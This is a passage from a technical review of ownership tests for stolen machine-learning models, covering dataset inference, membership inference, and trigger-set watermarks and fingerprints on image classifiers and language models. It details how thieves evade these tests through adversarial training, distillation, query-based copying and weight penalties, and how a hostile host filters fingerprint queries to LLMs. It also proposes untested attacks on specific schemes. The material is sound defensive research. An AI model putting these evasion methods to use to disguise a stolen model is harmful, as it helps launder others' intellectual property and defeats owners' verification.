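The larger sample could explain part of this. If the gap and the scatter stay the same, the t-statistic grows with the square root of the number of pictures. A p-value of 0.15 with ten pictures of each kind would become roughly 0.0004 with 100, which is close to what Zhu and colleagues found. This conversion is rough because the published p-values combine many draws. Maini and colleagues had used 50 private pictures when they claimed success against adaptive thieves, so a test with ten did not show dataset inference at its strongest.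 On CIFAR-100, however, the same conversion lowers the p-value only from 0.43 to about 0.29.

Sample size can't explain the rest of the disagreement. Zhu and colleagues got a p-value of about 0.002 with 100 pictures for an ordinary model trained on the stolen data, while Szyller and colleagues got 10⁻²¹ with ten pictures for the owner's model. Adversarial training made the theft easier to detect in one study and nearly impossible to detect in the other. The two teams' tests evidently differed greatly in sensitivity, and until someone finds out why, we can't rely on either result to predict what another study would find.

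Using more pictures can also strengthen a false accusation, as it did for the independent models on CIFAR-10. Zhu and colleagues' comparison of training methods includes no independent model, so it doesn't show how much of the signal came from the theft.

### What the disguise costs

In Szyller and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training lowered the stolen model's accuracy by 6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, accuracy fell from about 95% to 87%. How much loss is acceptable depends on how the model will be used. In a study of owners who combine several protections in one model, Szyller and Asokan set the limit at 10 points. By that standard, the loss from adversarial training would be acceptable on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100.

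Larger networks and better training methods have reduced how much accuracy adversarial training loses on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the adversarially trained models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with ordinary ones. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models classify 93.65% of unaltered pictures correctly on average, and the figure for CIFAR-100 is 74.87%. The leaderboard's newest entry dates from 2024, so these figures may understate what is possible now. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports a method that builds on a standard one and improves its accuracy on both unaltered and adversarial pictures from both datasets.

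Both leaderboard averages are slightly above the 92% and 73% accuracy of the owner's ordinary models in Szyller and colleagues' experiment. So a thief with enough computing power could in principle use adversarial training and still match the accuracy of the model they stole. But no one seems to have run dataset inference on these leading models, and their training often involves far more than replacing ordinary pictures with adversarial ones.

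A thief who used adversarial training would still end up with a less accurate model than ordinary training could have produced. When Bunzel compared adversarially trained models with published results for ordinary models of exactly the same architecture, the adversarially trained ones were less accurate by an average of 8 points on CIFAR-10 and 14 on CIFAR-100. The smallest losses were 2 and 7 points, respectively. The averages over all models are 8 and 17 points, but they rely partly on substitute architectures. The gap given for the most robust CIFAR-100 model also seems to come from subtracting a CIFAR-10 accuracy.

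The accuracy loss therefore deters some thieves more than others. Someone who wants to sell the best model on the market can't easily give up 8 points of accuracy, let alone 14. The loss matters much less to someone who only needs a model about as good as the original, or who has a simple task with few classes. The extra computation could be a bigger obstacle, since adversarial training needs larger networks and must generate new adversarial images throughout training.

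Szyller and colleagues suggest that a thief might recover the lost accuracy by fine-tuning the disguised model on additional data. They didn't test this, and ordinary fine-tuning might also undo some of the robustness that hid the model.

Thieves may not need adversarial training to evade dataset inference. Zhu and colleagues describe another way of retraining a stolen model that evaded it while losing about 1 point of accuracy on CIFAR-10 (p = 0.48) and 3 points on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes (p = 0.45). The accuracy lost through adversarial training therefore offers the owner little protection against a thief who knows of such methods.

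### Could the disguise make theft easier to detect?

Research on membership inference, which tries to determine whether a model trained on a particular example, shows that adversarial training can also leave stronger traces of the training data. Researchers usually use membership inference to measure privacy risks, but an owner could use it to check whether a suspect model trained on private pictures.

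Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested a simple way to guess whether a picture was in a model's training set. They guessed that it was if the model gave the picture's correct class a probability above some threshold. With equal numbers of training and new pictures, random guessing would be right half the time. Their guesses were right 57.4% of the time on an ordinary CIFAR-10 model and 74.9% of the time on an adversarially trained one, or 75.7% if they first altered each picture to mislead the model. They chose the threshold that worked best, so an outsider would do somewhat worse. Two other adversarial training methods also raised the accuracy of the guesses, to 67.2% and 67.1%, and the same pattern appeared on datasets of faces and clothing.

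An adversarially trained model leaks more about its training data because it becomes robust mainly on the pictures it trained on. When Song and colleagues attacked their model with alterations of up to 8/255, it still classified 96% of its training pictures correctly, but only 47% of new pictures. Adversarial training teaches the model to give the right answer throughout a small region around each training picture, but not around new pictures. This gives each training picture more influence on the model. *Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning* (2024) likewise attributes the greater leakage to overfitting, where a model fits its training data much better than new data.

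This suggests that the white-box version of dataset inference, which searches for the smallest alteration to a picture that changes the model's answer, might succeed where Blind Walk fails. It was weaker on ordinary models because training pictures also had adversarial examples close by, but in Song and colleagues' model most training pictures did not. With 50 private and 50 held-out pictures, about 48 of the private ones should withstand the attack and only 23 of the others, a difference far too large to be chance. But the attack uses the model's internal gradients, which show how each pixel affects the answer. An owner limited to queries would have to approximate the gradients or prepare the altered pictures on another model.

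A black-box test might not need the attack. In Song and colleagues' experiment, most of the improvement was already present on unaltered pictures. Their method requires the suspect to return probabilities, and a thief can return only the most likely class instead, but the owner could still count mistakes. Song and colleagues' adversarially trained model got 99.99% of its training pictures right and 87.25% of new ones. It would typically make no mistakes on 100 private pictures and 13 on 100 held-out ones. If the two sets were equally difficult for an innocent model, the probability that all 13 mistakes would fall in the held-out set is about one in 12,000. An ordinary model with 95% accuracy would make about five mistakes on the held-out pictures, which gives a probability of one in 34. On these figures, adversarial training would make the theft much easier to prove.

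Szyller and colleagues' results suggest that this may not hold for every disguised model. In their experiment, the thief's CIFAR-100 model misclassified 40% of new pictures. Blind Walk stops at the first wrong answer, so these pictures should have had distances close to zero. If the model had been almost perfect on its training pictures, the private and public distances would have differed a great deal, yet Δμ was only 0.11. Either the model also made many mistakes on its training pictures, or the distances did differ and the regressor's scores did not reflect it. The researchers report only test accuracy, so it is hard to tell which. They mention that membership inference might strengthen dataset inference, particularly against adversarially trained models that overfit.

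No one appears to have built an ownership test specifically for adversarially trained suspects and measured its false positive rate on innocent models trained the same way. The closest is MeFA, a fingerprinting method that combines membership guesses over many pictures. Zhu and colleagues ran it on 100 pictures and report that adversarial training didn't help a stolen model get past it. MeFA also caught some stolen models that dataset inference missed. For one trained with differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single example, dataset inference gave a p-value of 0.044, above their cut-off, while MeFA gave 10⁻¹⁷. But MeFA was not designed to address the weakness that Song and colleagues found, and it failed against the disguise that lowered accuracy less, by about 1 point.

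A thief who expected such a test could also train against it. *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization* (2018) penalises a model during training whenever a simulated attacker can tell its training examples from new ones. This brought membership inference close to random guessing, with a negligible loss in the model's accuracy. Adversarial regularization is different from adversarial training, so a thief who wanted to hide from both kinds of test would have to combine the two methods. A thief could also stop training before the model overfits, but Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues note in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) that even models that don't overfit can leak information about a small subset of their training data. An owner would have to find out which private pictures are in that subset and focus the test on them.

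The evidence would also have to distinguish the owner's pictures from similar ones. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) examined attacks that rarely mistake new examples for training examples overall. Their false positive rate was up to several thousand times higher on new examples from the same narrow groups as the training examples they had identified. An innocent developer in the same business as the owner may well have trained on pictures from those groups. Comparing against a random held-out part of the private data would largely correct for this.

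## Do watermarks and fingerprints on image classifiers survive a thief who retrains?

Watermarks and fingerprints are more direct tests than dataset inference because the owner only has to count how often the suspect model gives the expected answers to a trigger set. Many of these schemes work well against a thief who trains the stolen weights further, but a thief who uses the stolen model to train a new one is much harder to catch.

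### Planting a trigger set

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, watermarked a classifier by training it to memorise 100 abstract pictures, each labelled with a randomly chosen class such as "automobile". They added two of these pictures to each batch of ordinary training pictures. A large network has more weights than its task needs, so it can learn such exceptions with little effect on anything else. On CIFAR-10, the watermarked model classified 93.8% of test pictures correctly, compared with 93.4% for an unmarked model. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 73.7% and 74.0%. The watermarked models gave the assigned class for all 100 abstract pictures. The unmarked models did so for 7% of them on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100, about what chance would produce.

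Adi and colleagues then tried to remove the watermark by fine-tuning. They assumed the thief had the weights and as much training data and time as the owner. The thief could update only the network's last layer or all the layers, and could first reset the last layer to random values. If the owner had used the trigger pictures from the start of training, the model still recognised nearly all of them after fine-tuning. If the owner had introduced them only after the model was trained, the watermark was weaker, and resetting the last layer and retraining every layer removed much of it on CIFAR-100.

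These tests leave out a thief who trains a new model. Adi and colleagues acknowledge that such a thief can always escape, and their definition of an unremovable watermark excludes this case by allowing the thief much less time than training from scratch would take. They assume that anyone able to train a good model has no reason to steal one. But a thief who can query the owner's model doesn't need labelled data, which is often the most expensive part of building a classifier.

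### Copying a model without its watermark

A thief who copies a model through queries has no reason to ask about abstract pictures. In *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019) exploited this to remove three kinds of watermark: Adi and colleagues' abstract pictures, a logo that the owner adds to ordinary pictures, and a fixed pattern of noise added in the same way. The thief trained a copy on the marked model's top labels for unlabelled pictures of the kind the model was built for. The marked model labels normal pictures normally, so the copy learns the task without learning the special labels for watermarked pictures.

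| Dataset | Watermark | Expected answers the copy still gave | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Logo | 8.1% | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise pattern | 3.4% | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Abstract pictures | 20% | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Abstract pictures | 1% | 1.2 |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100, so three of the four watermarks disappeared. On MNIST, a simpler dataset of handwritten digits, all three kinds of watermark fell below 10% and the copies lost at most 0.3 points of accuracy. The CIFAR-100 thief had an advantage because some of its pictures were also in the owner's training data. In the other experiments, the researchers gave each side a separate half of the data.

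The abstract pictures on CIFAR-10 are an exception. Adi and colleagues' rule requires nearly all the expected answers, so it would not identify a copy that gives 20% of them as stolen. But if the trigger set had 100 pictures with random labels, an independent model would match about 10 of them, and the probability of it matching 20 or more would be about 0.002. An owner who compared the copy with independent models, instead of with the original, would have decent evidence of theft.

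Copying through queries saved the thief labelling work but not computing time. On CIFAR-10, the copy took 158 minutes to train, compared with 112 for the model watermarked with abstract pictures. A thief with the weights could remove the watermark much faster. Shafieinejad and colleagues penalised large weights until the network stopped giving the trigger pictures the owner's labels, then restored its accuracy by fine-tuning it on pictures that the stolen model had labelled. This took 33 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 10 minutes on CIFAR-100, where the owner had needed 203 minutes to train the model. Adi and colleagues had not included such a penalty in their own fine-tuning tests.

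Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues responded with *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (2021). In the earlier designs, a network can recognise trigger pictures using internal features that ordinary pictures hardly activate, so a copy trained on ordinary pictures doesn't learn those features. They added a term to the training loss that pushes the network to represent trigger pictures and ordinary pictures similarly. A copy that learns the ordinary features then tends to learn the watermark too, and a thief who damages the watermark also reduces the model's accuracy. They reported that an owner could claim a stolen copy with 95% confidence after fewer than 100 queries, but this allows a false positive rate of 5%, which is lenient for an accusation.

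In *SoK: How Robust is Image Classification Deep Neural Network Watermarking?*, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tested entangled watermarks and many other schemes on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet against a common set of removal methods. They concluded that none was robust in practice. Some schemes failed against attacks adapted to them, and others failed against well-known ways of copying a model that their designers had never tried. Each designer had tested against a fairly short list of attacks, and surviving those was little evidence that a scheme would survive others.

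### What does a certified watermark guarantee?

Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022) tried to end this cycle with a mathematical guarantee. In *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, they prove that a thief can't remove their watermark without changing the model's weights by more than a certain distance, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each weight.

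The proof works by adding random noise to the weights. Let A(w) be the share of expected answers that a model with weights w gives on the trigger set. The judge makes many noisy versions of the model by adding Gaussian noise g, with standard deviation σ, to every weight, and takes the median of their scores. If the thief changes the weights by v, and the length of v is at most r, then

$$\operatorname{median}\,A(w+v+g)\;\ge\;Q_{\Phi(-r/\sigma)}\big[A(w+g)\big].$$

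The right-hand side is a low quantile of the scores of the owner's noisy models, and Φ is again the normal distribution function. For r = 2σ, Φ(−2) is 0.023. So if at least 97.7% of the noisy versions of the owner's model score above some threshold, no weight change of length up to 2σ can push the median for the stolen model below it. The noise blurs the two sets of weights so much that a small difference between them can't change the scores by much. The guarantee holds however the thief chose v, so it covers any method of fine-tuning that stays within the distance. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2023) extended the guarantee to other ways of measuring the size of a weight change.

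The guarantee applies to the median score of noisy versions of the suspect model, and the owner needs the suspect's weights to make them. In a black-box test, the owner can only send queries and so sees only A(w + v), the score of the suspect itself. The theorem gives no lower bound for that score.

The guarantee also can't cover a thief who trains from scratch, however much the proof improves. A network with every weight set to zero would match the trigger set only by chance, so no valid guarantee can extend as far as that network, whose distance from the owner's model is the length of w. A network trained from different random weights usually ends up with weights of similar overall size but in an unrelated direction, so its distance from the owner's model is about √2 times the length of w, which is further than the zero network. If the thief chooses a different architecture, the distance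 isn't defined.

Distance between weights is a poor measure of how different two models are. In a network with the common ReLU activation, multiplying all the weights going into a hidden unit by 1,000 and dividing the weights coming out of it by 1,000 moves the model far from the original in weights without changing any answer. The theorem does not cover a copy made through queries, because such a copy is close to the original in behaviour but far from it in weights.

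### Fingerprints that only stolen copies should share

A fingerprint relies on behaviour the model already has, so it might pass to a copy that never sees a trigger set. Early fingerprints used inputs near the decision boundary. Cao, Jia and Gong's *IPGuard* (2021) found such inputs for a finished classifier and used them to recognise later altered versions of it. But training a new model moves the boundary, so an input very close to it can easily end up on the other side.

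Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum looked for inputs that would survive this, in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (2019). They wanted adversarial examples that fool stolen copies in the same way as the original but do not fool independent models, and they called these conferrable. To find them, the owner trains a group of copies on the original model's answers and a group of independent models on ordinary labels. For an altered input x and a chosen wrong class t, the owner then calculates

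$$\text{conferrability}(x,t)=p_{\text{stolen}}(x,t)\,\big(1-p_{\text{independent}}(x,t)\big),$$

where each p is the share of models in the group that answer t. An example that fools 90% of the copies and 20% of the independent models scores 0.72, while one that fools 90% of both scores only 0.09. The owner adjusts the alteration to raise this score and keeps the best examples as the fingerprint. The method assumes that copies inherit some mistakes from the original that other models don't make, even when those models learned the same task.

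Adversarial training threatens this scheme because it corrects wrong answers to slightly altered inputs, and the fingerprint consists of such answers. The thief doesn't need to know which ones the owner chose, since training against many small alterations tends to correct the model's response to others of the same size. In their own tests, Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum counted a model as stolen if it gave at least 75% of the expected answers. A new model that the thief trained adversarially from scratch gave only 15% and kept its accuracy.

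The owner could use larger alterations, which adversarial training may not cover. But larger alterations are more likely to fool independent models, which raises the risk of a false accusation.

Two schemes from 2025 don't rely on deliberately small alterations. AKH uses pictures that the protected model naturally gets wrong, and GMFIP trains a second network to generate the fingerprint inputs. Yang and Lai's *NaturalFinger* (2023) had already used a generator to produce natural-looking inputs on which stolen and independent models disagree. When a later team tested AKH and GMFIP on CIFAR-10, adversarial training weakened them badly, as the results below show, even though it doesn't directly correct inputs of this kind. Training that changes a model's answers to altered pictures evidently also changes its answers to many other unusual pictures.

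### How far from the boundary should a fingerprint be?

Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) expressed this trade-off as two inequalities in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*. Their scheme, AnaFP, starts from an image that the protected model classifies confidently. It finds the smallest change δ that alters the model's answer, then multiplies δ by a factor τ greater than 1. This moves the image past the decision boundary, to a point where the protected model gives the wrong answer more confidently.

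A classifier scores each class and picks the one with the highest score. Beyond the boundary, the new class's lead over the original grows with distance at some rate c, so at the fingerprint the lead is roughly (τ − 1)c‖δ‖. If the thief's retraining changes each class's score by at most ε, then in the worst case it lowers the new class's score by ε and raises the original's by ε. The stolen model therefore keeps the wrong answer if the lead is greater than 2ε, which requires τ to be greater than roughly 1 + 2ε/(c‖δ‖).

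Independent models should keep the right answer. Suppose they all give the original class a lead of at least m on the unaltered picture, and their scores change by at most L for each unit of distance. The alteration can then reduce that lead by at most 2Lτ‖δ‖, and this gives a maximum for τ. Together,

$$1+\frac{2\varepsilon}{c\lVert\delta\rVert}\;<\;\tau\;<\;\frac{m}{2L\lVert\delta\rVert}.$$

Some value of τ satisfies both conditions only if the left side is smaller than the right. Multiplying through by ‖δ‖ gives

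$$\lVert\delta\rVert+\frac{2\varepsilon}{c}\;<\;\frac{m}{2L}.$$

The right side is the distance within which independent models are sure to keep the original answer. The fingerprint must lie within that distance but far enough past the protected model's boundary to survive retraining. The owner can choose the picture, but ε depends on the training, which the thief controls. If retraining changes the scores enough, no value of τ satisfies both conditions. Fine-tuning starts from the stolen weights and may change the scores only a little. A newly trained copy has learned the original's answers on ordinary pictures, but it need not give similar scores at an unusual point beyond the boundary.

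These conditions were too strict to use as they stand. The owner can't examine every possible stolen and independent model, so AnaFP estimates ε, m and L from six of each. When Yang and colleagues used cautious estimates of m and L, no picture in CIFAR-10 met the conditions. They used the median of each instead, which produced 56 fingerprints. But half of the independent reference models then have a smaller lead than the formula assumes, and half have scores that change faster. The inequalities therefore still help to choose good fingerprints, but they no longer guarantee how the fingerprints will behave on a new model, so that has to be tested by experiment.

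### What the 2026 schemes achieved

A group that includes the designers of AnaFP published two related schemes in the same year. *IrisFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses inputs that lie where the regions of all the classes nearly meet. On CIFAR-10, the target is an input to which the protected model gives the chosen class a probability of 30% and each of the other nine about 8%. Each fingerprint is a group of five such inputs, and the owner uses 40 groups, or 200 queries. To choose the best groups, the owner compares nine deliberately made stolen models with nine independent ones, then sets a separate threshold for each group. A suspect counts as stolen if it passes enough of those thresholds.

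*LiteGuard* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) instead trains each input together with a small scoring function that turns the suspect's outputs into a number between 0 and 1. The owner averages the results of 100 such pairs. The scheme also uses versions of the models saved partway through training, so the owner doesn't have to train many extra ones. In the main experiments, the owner trained only one independent model. LiteGuard appears to work best with the probability of every class, which a thief may refuse to provide, while AnaFP and IrisFP need only the suspect's most likely class.

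All three papers report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen stolen model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen independent one. A perfect test has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. AnaFP and IrisFP were each tested on 120 stolen and 120 independent models per task, with 20 stolen models for each kind of retraining. LiteGuard was tested on 91 stolen models, including the original, and 100 independent ones.

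| Scheme | Dataset | AUC after adversarial training | AUC after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnaFP | CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 0.756 |
| AnaFP | CIFAR-100 | 0.930 | 0.596 |
| IrisFP | CIFAR-100 | 0.758 | 0.927 |
| IrisFP | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| LiteGuard | CIFAR-100 | 0.980 | 0.786 |

The AnaFP and LiteGuard results suggest that adversarial training is no longer much of a threat and that distillation is the main problem. On CIFAR-100, AnaFP barely distinguished distilled copies from independent models. Pruning the stolen model before distilling it lowered the AUC a little further, to 0.574. IrisFP, by contrast, recognised most distilled copies but did worse after adversarial training. On Tiny-ImageNet, its AUC after adversarial training was only 0.545 for a ResNet-18, compared with 0.863 for a MobileNet-V2.

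These differences don't show which scheme is best, because the retraining was evidently more severe in some papers than in others. The AnaFP and IrisFP experiments both included an older fingerprint, ADV-TRA, which follows a path of altered inputs across several decision boundaries. Both protected a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. After adversarial training, ADV-TRA had an AUC of 0.742 in the AnaFP experiments and 0.025 in the IrisFP experiments. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 0.886 and 0.338. A scheme that survived adversarial training in the AnaFP experiments might not have survived it in the IrisFP experiments.

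An AUC of 0.025 is far below the 0.5 expected by chance, which means nearly every stolen model matched the fingerprint less often than the independent models did. A likely reason is that ordinary independent models sometimes misclassify the altered inputs that fool the original, while adversarial training makes the stolen copies resist them. An owner couldn't reverse the test and treat a low score as a sign of theft, because an honest developer's model would probably score low too if it was adversarially trained for security.

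In the AnaFP experiments on CIFAR-10, the 2025 scheme AKH had an AUC of 0.627 after adversarial training and 0.616 after distillation. GMFIP, also from 2025, had AUCs of 0.711 and 0.591. AnaFP clearly performed better than both schemes.

### Was the thief trying to beat the scheme?

In all three papers, "adversarial training" means that the thief continues to train the stolen weights on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial pictures. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum's thief defeated conferrable examples by adversarially training a new model from scratch. None of the 2026 papers lists that attack among its tests. They include distillation into a new network, but with ordinary pictures. Szyller and colleagues point out that a thief with enough data could combine distillation with adversarial training. Distillation alone badly weakened AnaFP, and adding adversarial training seems unlikely to help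 the owner.

The researchers also fixed the thief's training in advance. Each thief applied a standard procedure with different random seeds and settings, and none tried to defeat a particular fingerprint. In IrisFP, the owner selected fingerprints using nine stolen models that had undergone fine-tuning, distillation and adversarial training, three of the six kinds of retraining in the final test. The weak results after adversarial training are more worrying because the owner had prepared for that attack, although the test used new models. AnaFP's reference models included distilled copies but no adversarially trained ones, so its 0.983 on CIFAR-10 comes from a fairer test of an unexpected attack. LiteGuard's main experiments used no retrained copies when making the fingerprints.

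A thief who knew about AnaFP could use the stolen model to find pictures it classifies confidently, find the smallest alterations that change its answers, and enlarge those alterations as the owner would. The thief could then train a new model to give the original answers to the altered pictures. These pictures would differ from the owner's but lie in similar positions relative to the model's decision boundaries. For IrisFP, the thief could make inputs near the point where all the classes meet and train on them with different labels. These attacks might fail or reduce accuracy too much, but the published experiments did not test them.

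The independent models provide a stronger test. AnaFP trained its independent models from scratch, using ten architectures and apparently the same public dataset as the protected model. Real competitors' data would usually have less in common with the owner's, so false accusations are more likely in this experiment than in many real disputes. However, the independent models all had ordinary training. This probably matters little for AnaFP and IrisFP, since adversarial training should make an innocent model match fewer wrong answers. The effect on LiteGuard is harder to predict, because its learned scoring functions could respond to robustness itself.

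### What an AUC leaves out

A judge needs a single threshold, but an AUC averages over all possible thresholds, including many that no one would use. The AnaFP paper reports results at one threshold for distilled copies on CIFAR-10. The test caught 80% of the copies and wrongly flagged 22% of the independent models as stolen. The older schemes did worse, with false positive rates from 27% to 47%.

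The AUC alone isn't enough to determine how much a stricter threshold would reduce power. If the scores of stolen and independent models followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.98 would mean 72% power at a 1% false positive rate. An AUC of 0.93 would mean 41%, and 0.756 only 9%. These conversions are rough, since under the same assumption AnaFP would catch 58% of distilled copies at a 22% false positive rate, but it actually caught 80%. Even with the same AUC, power could also be lower than these estimates at the low false positive rates that matter for an accusation.

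Geng and colleagues come closer to what an owner needs, because they plot IrisFP's power at false positive rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. But the plots cover each protected model as a whole and don't separate adversarially trained copies from those that were only pruned. Geng and colleagues also report the accuracy of the final verdicts, weighting stolen and independent models equally. The best accuracy for MobileNet-V2 on Fashion-MNIST, where IrisFP did especially well, was about 93.7%. If the two error rates were equal at that threshold, the test would wrongly flag about 6% of independent models as stolen.

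Establishing a low false positive rate would also require more test models. Even if a scheme flagged none of 120 independent models, its true false positive rate could be as high as 2.5% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would require testing about 300 independent models with no false positives, all at a threshold chosen beforehand.

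## Do fingerprints on language models survive a hostile host or a distiller?

A language model gives its owner more evidence than an image classifier does, because each answer can run to hundreds of words instead of a single label. It also gives the thief more room to interfere. Whoever hosts the model can screen the questions and alter the answers without retraining anything. Most published fingerprints fail against a host who does this deliberately. The main exceptions are statistical patterns spread over many answers, which can also pass to a new model trained on the owner's outputs.

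### Three ways to recognise a language model

In most schemes, the owner trains the model to memorise a fixed answer to each of a few secret questions. Instructional Fingerprinting uses questions made of random characters, while EditMF plants invented facts, such as the name of the hero of a nonexistent novel. The owner later asks the suspect model the same questions and looks for the planted answers, much as Adi and colleagues did with their abstract pictures.

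Other schemes leave the weights unchanged and search for a string of text that makes this particular model give a chosen answer. ProFLingo, for example, looks for strings that lead the model to answer that the sun rises in the north. Such prompts are the language-model counterpart of adversarial examples, and they usually look like gibberish. MergePrint also finds such prompts, but then trains the model to respond to them more strongly, so that they still work after someone merges the model with another.

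A statistical fingerprint doesn't depend on any particular answer. Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. In a red-green watermark, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine which part of the vocabulary counts as "green", and the model picks green tokens somewhat more often than it otherwise would. Developers invented such watermarks to identify machine-written text, but an owner can also train one into a model's weights, where it identifies the model. If a share ĝ of N tokens is green, and chance alone would give a share γ, the owner calculates

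$$Z=\frac{\hat g-\gamma}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)/N}}.$$

An independent model has no connection to the key, so its Z should vary around zero and exceed 3.1 in about one in a thousand tests.

### A host who knows the scheme

In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) attacked ten schemes covering all three designs. They assume that the thief has the weights of a fingerprinted model and sells access to it. The thief knows how the scheme works, but not the owner's secret questions, answers or key. The thief also has no other model of the same quality, or there would be little reason to steal this one.

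The thief has to keep paying customers satisfied, so Nasery and colleagues measured whether the model stayed useful as well as whether it evaded detection. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with roughly 1 to 8 billion weights. To measure usefulness, they compared accuracy with and without the interference on four benchmarks covering instruction-following, mathematics, science and factual recall. The table gives the share of fingerprint checks that failed. For some schemes they also tried more lenient matching, such as accepting the expected word anywhere in the answer.

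| Scheme | Design | Failed checks, overall result | Failed checks, lenient matching | Usefulness lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | Memorised answers | 100% | 100% | under 5% |
| Chain & Hash | Memorised answers | 100% | 95% | under 6% |
| Perinucleus | Memorised answers | 100% | 100% | under 5% |
| Implicit Fingerprints | Memorised answers | 100% | 100% | under 10% |
| FPEdit | Memorised answers | 100% | about 90% | about 10% |
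| EditMF | Memorised answers | 94% | about 95% on Qwen, 70% on Llama | almost none |
| ProFLingo, RoFL, MergePrint | Optimised prompts | 100% | not tested | almost none |
| Domain-specific watermark | Statistical pattern | 65% | not applicable | 8% |

Fingerprints that rely on memorised answers fail because the owner checks for particular words, which the host can keep out of the reply. Optimised prompts look so unlike customers' prompts that the host can refuse them while blocking almost no genuine traffic. A statistical pattern is harder to block, but it appears in every marked answer, so a host who studies enough of the model's text can learn part of the pattern and counteract that part.

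The percentages refer to individual checks, and an owner may still have a credible claim when most checks fail. EditMF's 94% means that checks failed for 15 of the 16 planted facts. The one remaining match could be significant, because an independent model is unlikely to name the invented hero of an invented novel. On the Llama model, about five of the 16 facts survived, which would be strong evidence.

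The same reasoning is riskier for Chain & Hash, where about six of 128 fingerprints survived under lenient matching. In one of Nasery and colleagues' examples, the question is about bougainvillea thorns and the expected answer is "Every", which an independent model could easily use somewhere in a sensible reply. So lenient matching helps against a hostile host but also produces more chance matches.

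### Why not memorise the answers less strongly?

Training a model until it reliably gives an odd answer also makes it assign that answer an unusually high probability. The host can see each token's probability, so the fingerprint stands out from ordinary replies. The host can then interfere only where the probability is suspiciously high and leave other answers alone, which is why the attacks do so little harm to the model's usefulness.

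Weaker training would make the answer less conspicuous, but Nasery and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which weakly memorised fingerprints disappeared after fine-tuning on unrelated data. A thief could therefore erase the fingerprint without trying to.

FPEdit plants its fingerprint by editing specific weights directly, which leaves the model less certain of the planted answer. The host therefore had to interfere more widely, which reduced the model's usefulness by about 10%, the largest loss in the table. Even so, about 90% of the fingerprint checks failed.

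Strong memorisation doesn't guarantee that a fingerprint survives either. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) fingerprinted three models using Instructional Fingerprinting and a version of Perinucleus, then fine-tuned each model in six ordinary ways. They tested each fine-tuned model five times. For each scheme, only one of the 18 fine-tuned models passed all five tests, and most passed none. They had adapted both schemes to chat models, which may have affected the results.

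### A watermark that appears only in French

The domain-specific watermark in the table is an early version of Gloaguen and colleagues' own scheme. The owner chooses a broad subject or language, such as French, and trains the model to watermark its answers only in that domain. During training, the model learns to imitate a frozen copy of the original, watermarked on French text and unchanged on everything else. The owner can then use any French question as a test, so a host has no short list of odd prompts to look for.

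To test a suspect, the owner asks 1,000 French questions, joins the answers and calculates Z, counting each repeated combination of tokens once. Gloaguen and colleagues estimate that this costs about 20 cents at a commercial model's prices. The scheme is robust because it uses so much text. If chance gives 25% green tokens and the thief's changes have reduced the model's share to 26%, Z would be only about 0.3 for one answer of 200 tokens. If the 1,000 answers contained 100,000 distinct combinations, Z would be about 7.3, which an independent model would almost never reach.

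Gloaguen and colleagues report that they detected the fingerprint in all 25 deployment scenarios they tried, including quantization, pruning, fine-tuning, and rewording or translating the questions and answers. They then tried five changes aimed at their own scheme, including further training on French conversations, an instruction to answer only in English, and a rewriting tool designed to remove red-green watermarks. The rewriting tool greatly weakened the signal in each answer, but about 50 questions were still enough to detect the fingerprint. The detection threshold allowed one false positive in a thousand, and the unmarked versions of the three models never exceeded it.

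The watermark lowers quality inside the chosen domain. Accuracy on a French benchmark fell by only one to three percentage points, but when another language model graded answers from 0 to 10, the largest model's average score in French dropped from 6.9 to 4.8. Its answers to general questions in English barely changed. A weaker watermark would do less damage but take more questions to detect.

The five targeted changes do not include the attack that Nasery and colleagues used on the early version, which made 65% of single-answer checks fail and raised the median p-value of a 200-token answer from about 10⁻¹¹ to 0.05. That attack still seems likely to fail against a test that uses many answers. About 35 of 100 answers would pass a 1% test, when an independent model should average one. A p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a Z of about 1.6, and if the remaining signal adds up from answer to answer,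 combining ten such answers would give a Z of about 5.2. Nasery and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could strengthen the test with more queries. No one appears to have run the 1,000-question test against their attack, so the result for many answers is an estimate.

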